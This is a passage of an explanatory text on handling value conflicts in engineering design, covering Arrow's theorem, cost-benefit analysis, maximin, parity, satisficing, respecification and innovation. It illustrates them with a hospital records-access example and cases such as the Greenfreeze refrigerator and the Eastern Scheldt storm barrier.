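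Because the model includes beliefs, it can distinguish actual conflicts from those that people only believe they face. A nurse may think that pressing the emergency button will get her into trouble, forcing her to choose between her patient and her job. If the privacy officer only wants to know why she pressed it, telling her so removes the conflict without any change to the software.

### Schwartz's map and the HM-Req score

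Some researchers start from a general theory of which values oppose each other. Shalom Schwartz arranged his ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed ones far apart. Self-direction, for instance, is opposite security, and power is opposite universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026) uses the theory to study what consumers need and reproduces a version of the map that Schwartz derived from 36 samples of people in 20 countries.

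The map is based on correlations between people's ratings of how important each of 56 more specific values, such as freedom or authority, was in their lives. A statistical technique called smallest space analysis then placed values with similar patterns of ratings close together on a flat surface. Distance on the map therefore reflects how people's priorities tend to go together, not whether two values lead to different designs in a particular project.

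*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) uses these distances to warn software teams of possible conflicts. Its framework is for systems that monitor people, such as factory robots that track workers to avoid hitting them. It builds on *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which sorted stakeholders' statements into Schwartz's four broad categories and compared the design decisions that followed from them.

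In HM-Req, the team first rewrites each monitoring requirement in a restricted form of English that names the stakeholders. Each stakeholder then picks one of the 56 values for that requirement and gives a reason. For every pair of stakeholders, a program measures the straight-line distance between their values on the map and scales it to lie between 0 (no conflict) and 1 (maximum conflict). If value *v* has the coordinates (x₁, y₁) and value *w* has (x₂, y₂), the simplest way to write this is:

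score(*v*, *w*) = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) ÷ the largest distance between any two values

In one example, a system uses GPS to track workers in dangerous parts of a factory. A worker chooses freedom, because he does not want the system to identify him. His manager chooses authority, because she wants to find out who is accountable after an accident. The product owner chooses health, because he wants to protect the workers. The worker and the manager get a score of 0.55, in the highest quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner get about 0.27. The team would therefore discuss the worker's and the manager's wishes first.

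Pfister and colleagues tested the restricted English more thoroughly than the score. The language could fully express 79% of 84 requirements that they had not used to develop it, and partly express another 18%. To evaluate the dashboard that displays the scores, they surveyed 17 people, mostly researchers and software or requirements engineers, and interviewed one expert. Sixteen of those surveyed thought it quite or extremely likely that the dashboard would make conflicts easier to detect. These are opinions about a prototype, and Pfister and colleagues say that only studies in real projects can show whether the score works. They also lacked Schwartz's original data, which makes their distances less precise.

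They warn that a low score is not evidence that stakeholders agree. In the hospital, an emergency doctor might choose health because she needs the whole record to treat people safely. A patient might also choose health, because she would stop seeing her psychiatrist if every doctor could read the psychiatrist's notes. Their score would be 0, though they want opposite designs. A high score also doesn't make a requirement unacceptable. The factory worker and his manager might both be happy with an alarm that identifies people only if there is an accident. The short reasons stakeholders write down are therefore at least as important as the number.

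The dashboard's overview can also hide a minority's disagreement, because it colours each requirement by the average score of all pairs. If five stakeholders choose the same value and a sixth chooses one that is 0.9 away, ten of the fifteen pairs score 0 and the average is only 0.3. The detailed view shows the individual scores, so a team should check it before deciding that a pale requirement is harmless.

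The program can also miss conflicts between requirements, because it compares stakeholders only within a single requirement. The hospital's staff and patients might choose similar values for the rule that blocks unconnected staff, and again for the rule that gives emergency doctors access within five seconds. Both requirements would then get low scores, and the team might not notice the conflict until a doctor from another ward was locked out.

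## Scoring and weighing conflicting values

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice of records system down to two designs. Design A gives strict access. A doctor can open a record only if the duty roster or a referral connects her with the patient, and otherwise she has to wait for a colleague to approve her request. Design B gives open access with logging. Any doctor or nurse can open any record at once, and the privacy officer checks the log afterwards. The team scores both designs out of ten (the figures are invented):

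| | Confidentiality | Speed | Total | Total if speed counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict access) | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| B (open access with logging) | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

Design A scores higher on confidentiality and B on speed, and neither value takes priority, so this is a value conflict. The simplest way to settle it is to add up the scores, which gives A 12 points and B 11. But if the team had scored speed out of twenty instead of ten, every speed score would have doubled and B would have won by 17 points to 15, even though the designs were the same.

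Such a sum is meaningful only if the scores share a unit. Let *w* be the number of confidentiality points that one speed point is worth on the original scale. A is then worth 9 + 3*w* and B is worth 5 + 6*w*, so B is better whenever *w* is more than 4/3. Adding the original scores sets *w* at 1, which favors A, and doubling the speed scores sets it at 2, which favors B. Either value might be right, but the team has given no reason for either, and the first isn't neutral just because it is called "equal weight".

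### Arrow's theorem

Instead of assigning numbers, the team could rank the designs by each value, which requires no unit. It would then need a way to combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem in how a society could combine its members' rankings into one. Around 1950, he proved that no procedure can do this and also meet a few conditions that look modest.

Maarten Franssen, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argued in 2005 that the theorem applies equally to an engineer who compares designs by several criteria. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, describes the wider debate over whether the theorem matters in engineering design. With values in the place of voters, the conditions are:

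- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works in whatever order each value ranks the designs.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every value ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single value whose preference for one design over another always prevails.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each value ranks X against Y, and not on any third design.

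The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. The theorem therefore does not apply while the hospital considers only A and B, although counting the values that favor each design would produce a tie. It would apply if the hospital added a third design.

Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose three values rank three designs like this:

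| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Y | Z | X |
| Accountability | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on confidentiality and accountability, Y beats Z on confidentiality and speed, and Z beats X on speed and accountability. These results form a cycle, so they don't give the team a ranking. If the team compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, it will buy Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it will buy X. The design compared last wins, so whoever sets the order determines which design the team buys.

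Awarding points for each rank avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose four designs each get four points for coming first on a value, three for second, two for third and one for last. They rank P, Q, R, S on confidentiality, and Q, P, R, S on both speed and accountability. Q wins with 11 points to P's 10. Then the suppliers of R and S improve their encryption, so that both overtake Q on confidentiality. Q drops to 9 points and P wins, though P and Q have not changed and still rank the same way against each other on every value. Gaertner notes that Clive Dym and colleagues defend an equivalent method for engineers because it often produces good designs. It may well do so, but a supplier could help its favourite by adding a few carefully chosen weak designs to the shortlist.

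### How much the theorem matters for design

Unlike voters, the values in a design project seldom count equally. Franssen noticed this difference, and Gaertner thinks it is easy to accommodate by counting an important criterion several times or adding another closely related to it.

Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson made a more serious objection in 1999, arguing that engineering criteria are too orderly to produce cycles because nearly all of them say that less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Majority voting would give a consistent ranking if all the designs could be placed along a single line so that every criterion had one peak and fell away on both sides. Gaertner replies with four machines, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power. Low weight ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the ratio of power to weight ranks them *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*, and low cost ranks them *d*,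 *a*, *b*, *c*. Each criterion is ordinary, but by majority vote *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral value's ranking of the options is fixed, unlike a voter's. Strict access will always rank above open access on confidentiality, so it seems pointless to demand a procedure that could handle the opposite ranking. This objection is reassuring for a single decision, since the theorem rules out a general procedure but not a sensible answer in a particular case. It is less reassuring for a hospital that wants to write its scoring rules before testing the designs, because it does not yet know how they will rank on each value.

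Scoring methods in actual use can quite often select a wrong or arbitrary design. In the engineer Stuart Pugh's popular method, designers choose one design as a baseline and mark every other design as better, worse or the same on each criterion. Collopy, in *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory*, worked through all possible rankings for various numbers of designs and criteria. In about a third of cases for a typical application, the selected design was wrong or depended on the arbitrary choice of baseline. That share may differ in real projects, which may not produce all rankings equally often, and Pugh himself told designers to use the marks for guidance and not to add them up. Collopy also credits the method with encouraging designers to create new options.

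### Three kinds of measurement that avoid the theorem

Arrow allowed only rankings, whereas scores like 9 and 3 also indicate how far apart the designs are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that such scores still don't solve the problem unless they can be compared across people, or in this case across values. The doubled speed scores illustrate why this comparison is needed.

How much a score can tell the team depends on its scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like first, second and third. An *interval* scale also gives meaningful differences, as a thermometer does, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so a two-metre plank really is twice as long as a one-metre plank. Van de Poel lists three kinds of measurement that would each allow a team to combine values without breaking Arrow's other conditions:

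| Measurement | What the team has to know | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio measurability | How much of each value a design has, on a separate scale with a true zero for each value | Multiply the scores |
| Unit commensurability | How much one step on one value's interval scale is worth in steps on another's | Add the scores after converting them |
| Level commensurability | Whether a given level of one value is better or worse than a given level of another | Compare the designs' weakest points |

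Multiplying the scores gives A 27 points and B 30. Doubling the speed scores leaves B ahead, by 60 to 54, so the choice of unit no longer matters. It still matters where the scale's zero is set, because adding ten to both speed scores would make A win by 117 to 80. The method also requires that scores are never negative. Franssen doubts that anyone can measure a value on a ratio scale, and it is hard to say what confidentiality multiplied by speed would be. Van de Poel knows of no design method that multiplies scores this way.

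A more modest solution is to grade each design on every value using a shared scale of "excellent", "good", "acceptable", "poor" and "terrible", then rank the designs by their middle grade. With an odd number of values, this method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. It works only if "poor" means the same for speed as for confidentiality, which is a form of level commensurability. The middle grade can also hide a serious weakness. For example, a system with excellent speed, good accountability and terrible confidentiality is rated "good" overall.

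### Cost-benefit analysis

*Cost-benefit analysis* expresses every advantage and disadvantage in money and compares the totals. Money provides a common unit and a true zero, so the theorem no longer applies. For the hospital, the analyst would put a price on doctors' time, harm to patients whose records arrive too late, and each loss of confidentiality.

Doctors' time is fairly easy to price, but confidentiality has no market price, so the analyst would have to ask patients what it is worth to them, and the wording of the question matters. Studies of nature conservation have found that people offer less money to keep a piece of nature than they demand as compensation for giving it up. Suppose B would save the hospital €400,000 a year compared with A, and 10,000 patients would each pay €20 a year for A's stricter protection. The protection is then valued at €200,000 a year, and B wins. If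 the analyst asks how much compensation they would want for losing it, and each says €100 a year, it is valued at €1 million, and A wins.

More careful surveys might narrow this gap, but they can't determine which question is right. Asking patients what they would pay for confidentiality assumes they have to buy it from the hospital, while asking what they would accept to give it up assumes it is already theirs. The analyst therefore has to take a view on patients' rights before calculating anything.

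Money is also an imperfect measure of how much something matters to people. An extra €100 a month matters far more to someone who lives on €100 than to someone who lives on €10,100. A poor patient may offer little for her privacy because she needs the money for food. Adding up the offers would then give her fears less weight than a rich patient's.

Even if everyone accepts the prices, the result can depend on the discount rate and the rule for choosing between options. Analysts usually *discount* future costs, since money invested now earns interest. A leak that would cost €1 million in twenty years counts as about €554,000 today at a discount rate of 3%, but only about €258,000 at 7%. The rule for choosing matters when, for example, one system costs €1 million and brings benefits of €3 million, while another costs €4 million and brings €7 million. The second has the larger net benefit, but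 the first returns more per euro spent.

Analysts sometimes leave out of a cost-benefit analysis what they cannot price. A 1959 analysis of the Dutch plan to close off the Eastern Scheldt, a sea inlet, treated flood safety as impossible to express in money and did not consider the effects on nature. Such an analysis cannot help people choose between safety and nature. A hospital can still use cost-benefit analysis to compare server and staffing costs, as long as nobody treats the total as a judgment about confidentiality.

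### Direct trade-offs

A team can also trade one value for another without converting either into money, by asking the people concerned how much confidentiality they would give up for a given gain in speed. This *direct trade-off* requires an interval scale for each value and a rate of exchange between them (*w*). If the people consulted agree that a speed point is worth 1.5 confidentiality points, A scores 13.5 and B scores 14, so B wins. The advantage over simple addition is that the rate is explicit, so patients and doctors can dispute it.

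The rate at which a team would trade confidentiality for speed may vary along the scale. Suppose that raising speed from 3 to 4 prevents dangerous delays and is worth two points of confidentiality, but that each further step only saves doctors some annoyance and is worth half a point. Moving from A to B raises speed from 3 to 6, which is worth three points of confidentiality (2 + ½ + ½), but loses four, so A is better. A team that asked only about the first step and applied its rate to all three would have valued the gain at six points and chosen B. Teams should therefore ask how much confidentiality the whole change in speed is worth.

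Some exchanges offend people even when the offer is generous. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and a higher offer would probably make them more so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such exchanges *taboo trade-offs*. The hospital would face one if a marketing company offered to pay for a new children's ward in return for the names of patients with depression.

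Raz concludes that valuing companionship partly means believing that one can't measure it against money. In his view, someone who prefers money is not acting against reason but has chosen a life in which real companionship is impossible, so companionship is not simply worth more. The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). She argues that if two things were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, but people who refuse to sell a friendship would gladly give up money to gain one. Their refusal therefore seems to show that they rank friendship far above money, at least up to some large sum.

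Chang's view fits the hospital better because the team can explain that the marketing offer is wrong because patients gave their information for treatment. Many taboos plausibly protect a moral obligation, which sets a minimum that nobody may trade away. Above that minimum, trade-offs can be ordinary. In Chang's example, an emergency doctor could save more lives by working twenty hours a day but works sixteen and has a decent meal. The doctor has not misjudged the value of human life. If the hospital refused to trade off any confidentiality, it would have to hide a patient's allergies from the doctor treating her.

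### Maximin

The *maximin* rule is to choose the design whose lowest score is highest. A's lowest score is 3, for speed, and B's is 5, for confidentiality, so the hospital should choose B. The team only needs to judge that A does worse on speed than B does on confidentiality, without setting an exchange rate between the two values.

That judgement is difficult because the result depends on how the values are scaled. If the team doubles the speed scores again, A's lowest score becomes 6 while B's remains 5, so the maximin choice changes from B to A. The same doubling changes the choice by simple total from A to B. Maximin helps only if the team can explain why a 5 is equally good on both scales. The team might define a 5 as "causes complaints every week but no serious harm" and check both designs against that description. These comparisons soon become laborious when there are many designs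 and values.

Maximin makes sense where one serious weakness could ruin a system, because it picks the option whose lowest score is highest. But it ignores all the other scores. Suppose a programmer changes B so that its confidentiality falls from 5 to 4.9 and its speed rises from 6 to 10. Maximin still ranks the old version higher, and would however large the gain in speed. A hospital that followed the rule strictly would reject a large improvement for emergency patients to avoid a loss of privacy that hardly anyone would notice.

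### Incommensurable but comparable

Cost-benefit analysis and direct trade-offs both fail if the values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures them. The idea comes from ancient Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans discovered that whole numbers cannot express the ratio between a square's side and its diagonal. Aristotle applied the idea to values, though he also suggested that money might measure different goods well enough for practical purposes.

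Chang distinguishes a weak claim, that no single unit measures *all* values, from a strong one, that no unit measures even two particular values. If the weak claim is true, cost-benefit analysis cannot be accurate for everything. The hospital might still find an exchange rate between confidentiality and speed, which only the strong claim rules out.

Even the strong claim doesn't imply that the options are *incomparable*. Nobody can count units of fairness, but a waiting list that puts the sickest patients first is clearly fairer than one that puts the director's friends first. People can often rank things without a unit, or compare them roughly. A comparison also has to be made in some respect. A is better than B for confidentiality and worse for speed, and the difficult question is which is the better records system for this hospital, all things considered. Writers use these terms differently.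 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that, after long discussion, the team judges neither A nor B to be better. It would be natural to conclude that they are equally good and toss a coin. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that this can be a mistake. Let A+ be a version of A that opens each record a tenth of a second faster:

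1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. If confidentiality and speed had an exact exchange rate of 4/3, A and B would be equal, and a difference of a tenth of a second in speed would settle the choice. Most people who find the choice hard would probably still find it hard after that change, which supports the third premise. Raz makes the same point with a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one.

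There are several explanations of what is going on in such cases, and they give a hospital different advice:

| Explanation | How A and B are related | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but the team can't tell which | Gather more evidence if it can |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that A is better | Accept that it may also be unclear which choice is justified |
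| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between them | Choose without a justification, on Chang's view |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Choose either, and commit to it |

*Parity* is Chang's own proposal. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been more creative, but their arts are so different that calling them exactly equal would be odd. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small step can't make two comparable artists incomparable, he must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. *Hard Choices* (2017) explains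 typical hard choices by parity rather than by ignorance, incommensurability or incomparability.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". He likens it to the ancient puzzle which reasons that, because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, a single grain must be a heap. Chang anticipated the problem of vagueness, but Elson argues that her defence covers only one of the two ways it could undermine the argument. Other philosophers think vagueness alone explains the hard cases, since everyone accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases. The small-improvement argument cannot show which of these explanations is right, because a team that merely didn't know which design was better would react to an improvement of a tenth of a second in the same way.

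### Parity and commitment in design

In 2022 the philosopher Atay Kozlovski applied parity to value sensitive design. He argued that the approach's methods for handling value conflicts give no guidance when the values are incommensurable, and that adding an ethical theory does not help if the theory contains several basic values. Van Wynsberghe's standard for care robots, for example, includes both attentiveness and competence, which may favour different robots.

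Kozlovski's main example is a choice between two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the other scores 3 and 9. If 3 is an unacceptable level of security, the first reactor is the better choice. If both reactors are acceptable and neither is better overall, he regards them as on a par, since they are too different to be interchangeable. Further study of the facts can't settle the choice, because the facts provide no further reasons for choosing either one.

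Here he borrows Chang's distinction between *given reasons*, which come from the facts, and *will-based reasons*, which people create by committing themselves. Promises create reasons in a similar way. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a reason to turn up that she didn't have before. When the given reasons don't settle the choice, a group can commit itself to an option, which then becomes the rational one to choose. A committee might commit itself to being a green community and build the more sustainable reactor. Similarly, the hospital might commit itself to being a place where nobody has to worry about her secrets getting out, and choose A.

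Unlike a coin toss, a commitment gives the hospital a reason to stick to its choice. Suppose the hospital buys A without making a commitment, and a year later considers a slightly worse version of B. If the two are on a par, it can justify switching. A year after that, it can justify switching again, to a slightly worse version of A. Each switch is defensible, but the hospital ends up with a worse system than it started with. A commitment to confidentiality would have prevented the first switch, but so would simpler measures, such as counting the cost of retraining everyone.

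According to Kozlovski, a group cannot make just any choice rational by committing itself to it, because given reasons always take priority and a commitment cannot rescue an option that they exclude. This protects the hospital from absurd choices, but it doesn't stop anyone from claiming parity without looking for evidence. A director who prefers B could declare the designs on a par before anyone had measured how long A delays a doctor, and no test exists that would expose him. The team should therefore treat parity as a last resort and record what evidence it looked for first.

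The hospital also may not need parity at all. Sen defends a view on which a choice is justified if no other option is better, which would let the hospital pick A or B even if they are incomparable. Chang requires a positive relation between the options, but she too would let the hospital choose either design. Her account mainly adds the commitment, and a hospital could make one without believing in a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good".

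The most serious difficulty is whose commitment counts. Someone who chooses a career bears the consequences herself, but when the hospital's director commits the hospital to speed, the consequences fall on the patient whose neighbour in the billing department learns of her psychiatric admission. She made no such commitment, and it is hard to see how the director's decision gives her a reason to accept the loss of privacy.

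Kozlovski admits that nobody has properly worked out who should make the commitment. As a rule of thumb, he suggests the people whom the design affects. His example is a social media feed that could show users either a variety of opinions or mostly ones they agree with. The company could choose for everyone, each user could choose for herself, or the public could decide through its government if the feed affects society as a whole. In the hospital, each patient could choose between strict and open access to her own psychiatric notes. The person with the most to lose would then make the commitment, but an emergency doctor would no longer know in advance whether the next patient's notes would open at once.

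## Thresholds, respecification and new designs

Some results would be unacceptable however the hospital divides up the choice between strict and open access. A doctor might not find out in time that an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin, or a billing clerk might read her neighbour's psychiatric notes without anyone noticing. The team could therefore set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets all the minimums. This is *satisficing*, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. It means deciding what would be good enough and taking an option that reaches that level, instead of searching for the best one.

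Design A (strict access) scored 9 for confidentiality and 3 for speed, and design B (open access with logging) scored 5 and 6. If the hospital requires at least 5 for each value, only B passes. If it requires 6, neither does, and if it requires 3, both do. Satisficing sorts designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones without ranking them further, so it can leave the team with one design, several or none. But it needs less information than direct trade-offs or maximin, because nobody has to compare scores for one value with scores for the other. Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle, since satisficing doesn't produce a full ranking.

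### Where the minimums come from

A director who prefers B could look at the scores, set both minimums at 5 and present the result as a matter of principle. To prevent this, the team should set the minimums before it scores the designs and take them from sources outside the decision. Van de Poel suggests laws, technical standards, company policy and moral obligations.

Laws and standards are easy to cite, but they may have been written for older technology. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* (Ishmaev, Vermaas and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem, drawing on 19 interviews with researchers and support staff at TU Delft. For example, new composite materials can reduce an aircraft's fuel consumption, but inspectors cannot check them with the tests they use for aluminium. Company policy is a weaker source because the organisation that wrote it, such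 as a hospital, can change it.

Moral obligations give the best reason for setting a minimum, but it can be hard to say exactly where an obligation begins. A doctor clearly must learn of a patient's deadly allergy in time, but it is less clear whether that means within ten seconds or thirty.

Any exact minimum also means that a tiny shortfall can rule out a design, however well it scores on other values. A minimum of 5 rules out the faster version of B that maximin rejected, which scores 4.9 for confidentiality and 10 for speed. Satisficing also ignores losses that don't take a score below the minimum. A design would still pass if its confidentiality score fell from 9 to 5.

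Whether the team should reject the faster version of B depends on why the threshold is 5. If a violent former husband could find a patient's address in any system that scores lower, the team should reject the version even though its screen is faster. If somebody chose 5 because it is half of ten, the team should reconsider the threshold. Nobody can measure confidentiality to a tenth of a point, so a score just below 5 is a reason to examine the design again.

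### A refrigerator that could burn

Engineers satisficed when they looked for a new refrigerator coolant in the late 1980s. *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design* (Van de Poel, 2001) reconstructs the search. Household refrigerators commonly used CFC 12, which damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal treaty of 1987 called for large cuts in such substances. A replacement had to be safe, healthy and better for the environment. The engineers took "safe" to mean that the coolant did not burn, a requirement they found in the safety code of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers.

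The chemistry made these requirements hard to combine. Coolants of this kind are hydrocarbons, such as methane or ethane, in which chlorine or fluorine atoms replace some of the hydrogen. Those with more hydrogen left break down sooner in the atmosphere, so they do less harm to the ozone layer and the climate, but they also burn more easily.

In December 1987 two American engineers, McLinden and Didion, plotted the possible compounds in a triangle and left one area blank for those with acceptable flammability, toxicity and time in the atmosphere. They recommended starting the research there. Van de Poel points out that drawing this area involved an implicit value judgement about how much of each drawback was acceptable. Much of the industry settled on HFC 134a, a compound from the blank area. Chemical companies also liked it because it was fairly expensive and they could patent parts of the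 production process.

Over a hundred years, HFC 134a warms the climate 1,300 times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. The figure is 8,500 times for CFC 12 and 140 times for HFC 152a, a flammable alternative. Environmental groups objected to HFC 134a's warming effect and argued that a flammable coolant did not necessarily make a refrigerator unsafe. Greenpeace found a company in the former East Germany, Foron, that was willing to build a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons. In August 1992 the two collected more than 50,000 orders for this "Greenfreeze", and within months the main German manufacturers switched to the hydrocarbon isobutane. German authorities certified the Greenfreeze as safe that December. According to TU Delft's *3.2 Case Study*, many countries and companies have since adopted the technology.

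The manufacturers replaced the requirement that the coolant must not burn with one that the whole refrigerator must have a low risk of exploding, which they could meet with a flammable coolant. They did not decide that the climate mattered more than safety. Their change is an example of *respecification*, in which designers replace one adequate specification of a value with another that removes the conflict. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel's approach assumes that many dilemmas arise between specific moral rules, not at the most abstract levels of morality. In those cases, changing a rule can help designers resolve the dilemma without giving up the value behind the rule.

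The environmental requirement could also be specified in several ways. One measure counts only the warming from the coolant itself, while another adds the emissions from generating the refrigerator's electricity. A coolant that warms the climate less but makes the refrigerator use more power might look better over 20 years and worse over 500. Engineers who choose the period therefore also take a view on what people owe future generations.

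### When respecification weakens a value

A team can check a new specification by asking why people wanted the old one. People wanted a nonflammable coolant to prevent fires and explosions at home. If the risk from the whole appliance is very low, the new requirement serves that purpose about as well. The German certification was evidence that someone other than the manufacturer had examined the risk.

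Other changes give up part of what the value was meant to protect. Van de Poel considers relaxing the rule that biofuels must not compete with food production to a rule that they should compete as little as possible. The new rule allows fuels that raise food prices somewhat. That may be a sensible concession given the benefit to the climate, but it would harm people who struggle to buy food.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas *always* makes it less demanding. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) quote him with approval in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, though they also defend a milder kind of revision. Hansson's objection does not seem to apply to the refrigerator case, because the obligation to protect households stayed the same and only the engineering requirement changed. It does apply to what the economist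 Timur Kuran calls *casuistry*, "the use of stratagems to circumvent a value without discarding it formally".

The hospital could easily do this by replacing "Only people treating a patient open her record" with "Only hospital employees open a patient's record". Design B would then satisfy confidentiality completely, but the billing clerk, as an employee, could be given access to her neighbour's notes without breaking the rule. Design A requires a colleague to approve a request from a doctor with no recorded link to the patient. A more honest change would let somebody check the request shortly after the doctor opens the record instead. The hospital should admit that this still weakens confidentiality a little, because a curious doctor could read the record before anyone checked.

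Designers can also reconsider the conception of a value, which is one level above its specification. In van de Poel's seat belt example, the alarm restricts drivers' freedom if freedom means having no constraints, but if it means being able to make considered choices, the alarm only reminds drivers of something they may have forgotten. Van de Poel thinks that even a car that won't start until the belt is fastened could be compatible with this second kind of freedom if the driver chose the system or endorses the law that requires it, though a driver who objects to the law has still lost the choice.

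### A barrier that closes in storms

Sometimes no existing design meets any acceptable version of the requirements, and engineers have to invent a new one. In 1953 a flood in the Dutch province of Zeeland killed more than 1,800 people. The government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, a sea inlet. From the end of the 1960s environmentalists and fishermen opposed the plan because it would stop the tides and turn the salt water fresh. They wanted higher dikes around the inlet instead. In June 1972 students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would normally let the water through but close when a flood threatened. The Netherlands later built such a barrier.

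The barrier only partly resolved the conflict. A closed dam would still have been safest, and higher dikes best for nature. But the barrier made the loss of either value much smaller, because the two values need protection at different times. The wildlife needs the tides nearly every day, while the people behind the dikes need the sea kept out for a few hours during a storm.

The same is true in the hospital, where patients need confidentiality all year round and doctors need unrestricted access only in emergencies. The programmers therefore propose design C, which adds an emergency button to A's roster check. The software logs each use of the button, and the privacy officer reviews every one. The team gives C 7 points for confidentiality and 6 for speed.

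C passes whether the minimum for each value is 5 or 6. It is as fast as B and protects confidentiality better, so the team can drop B. A is slower than C but protects confidentiality best, so the choice between them is a value conflict by van de Poel's definition. The team can avoid weighing A against C only because A is unacceptably slow.

Smartphone apps that warned people about contact with someone who had COVID-19 are an example of innovation in software. Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021) argue in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* that "health versus privacy" was a false dilemma. Privacy concerns led Norway, Lithuania and Germany to abandon apps that collected data centrally. Apps that used changes Apple and Google had made to their operating systems collected very little Bluetooth data and stored none of it centrally, and more people in Europe adopted them. However, high uptake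 does not show that these apps slowed the disease. Without evidence that they did, the designers had shown how to protect privacy but not how to protect both privacy and health.

### Innovation as moral progress

Van den Hoven and colleagues claim that innovation of this kind can be moral progress. They start from Kuran's idea of *moral overload*, in which a person cannot meet all her moral obligations at once. Even a justified choice leaves a *moral residue*, because she has left some duty unfulfilled and may feel guilt or regret. The philosopher Ruth Marcus concluded that people have a further duty to arrange things so that their obligations do not clash.

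In an everyday example, parents who cannot find a babysitter have promised to attend their new neighbours' party but also have to look after their baby. In ancient Greece they would have had to fail in one of these duties, but a baby monitor lets them fulfil both. Van den Hoven and colleagues infer that engineers are responsible for designing technology that enables people to do what they ought to do, as well as for meeting their clients' requirements.

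They express the idea with a *moral opportunity set*, which contains the feasible designs that meet every moral minimum. If *X* is the set of feasible designs, *vᵢ(x)* is how well design *x* does on value *i*, and *tᵢ* is the minimum for that value, the moral opportunity set is:

*Xₘ* = { *x* in *X* : *vᵢ(x)* ≥ *tᵢ* for every value *i* }

If a design must score at least 6 on each value, neither A nor B qualifies, so the set is empty until the programmers invent C, which becomes its only member. What is feasible depends on money as well as technology. If the hospital employed enough doctors to approve A's requests within seconds, even at night, A might reach a 6 for speed and join C in the set.

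Van den Hoven and colleagues count an innovation as moral progress when it improves *all* relevant values. Strictly, C would not count whether the hospital previously used A or B, because it is less confidential than A and no faster than B. The storm barrier would not count as progress over a closed dam, which is safer. Both look more like progress by the standard behind the moral opportunity set, since people who had no acceptable option now have one. But that standard depends on the minimums, so a hospital could make a new system look like progress by setting them just above what its old system achieved.

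They also point out that an innovation can make a new value relevant. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves radioactive waste for future generations. Prenatal tests give parents a new choice, which some may find agonising. C creates a smaller problem of this kind, because managers could use its log to judge doctors, who might then hesitate to press the button.

A further danger is the *technological fix*, a technical answer to a social problem. Better harvests do little to reduce hunger if the main cause is how food, income and land are distributed. Many dilemmas also result from earlier decisions, as Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven note about health budgets that governments had cut before the pandemic. If doctors wait for approval under A because the hospital has reduced its night staff, C would solve the access problem but leave the wards short of doctors.

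Frank (2019) defines moral progress differently, as discovering and applying new values or becoming sensitive to new sources of harm. Her paper, *What Do We Have to Lose?*, is about technologies that would make it easier to behave well. She rejects the worry that people might make less progress if technology spared them the struggle. On her definition, passing two tests would not be enough to make C progress. The hospital would make progress if, for instance, staff reviewing the overrides learned that some patients had reasons to fear colleagues the staff had always trusted.

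### Van de Poel's procedure

Van de Poel combines the methods into a procedure for conflicts between moral values:

1. *Rule out the unacceptable.* The designers identify clear and uncontroversial moral obligations, express them as minimums they can test, and exclude every design that falls short.
2. *Innovate.* They look for new designs whether or not any have survived, since a better one may be possible.
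3. *Choose.* If one design meets all the minimums, they take it. If several do, they compare them, preferably by direct trade-offs. If none does, they ask whether they should build the product at all, and whether they can respecify a value without playing down an obligation.

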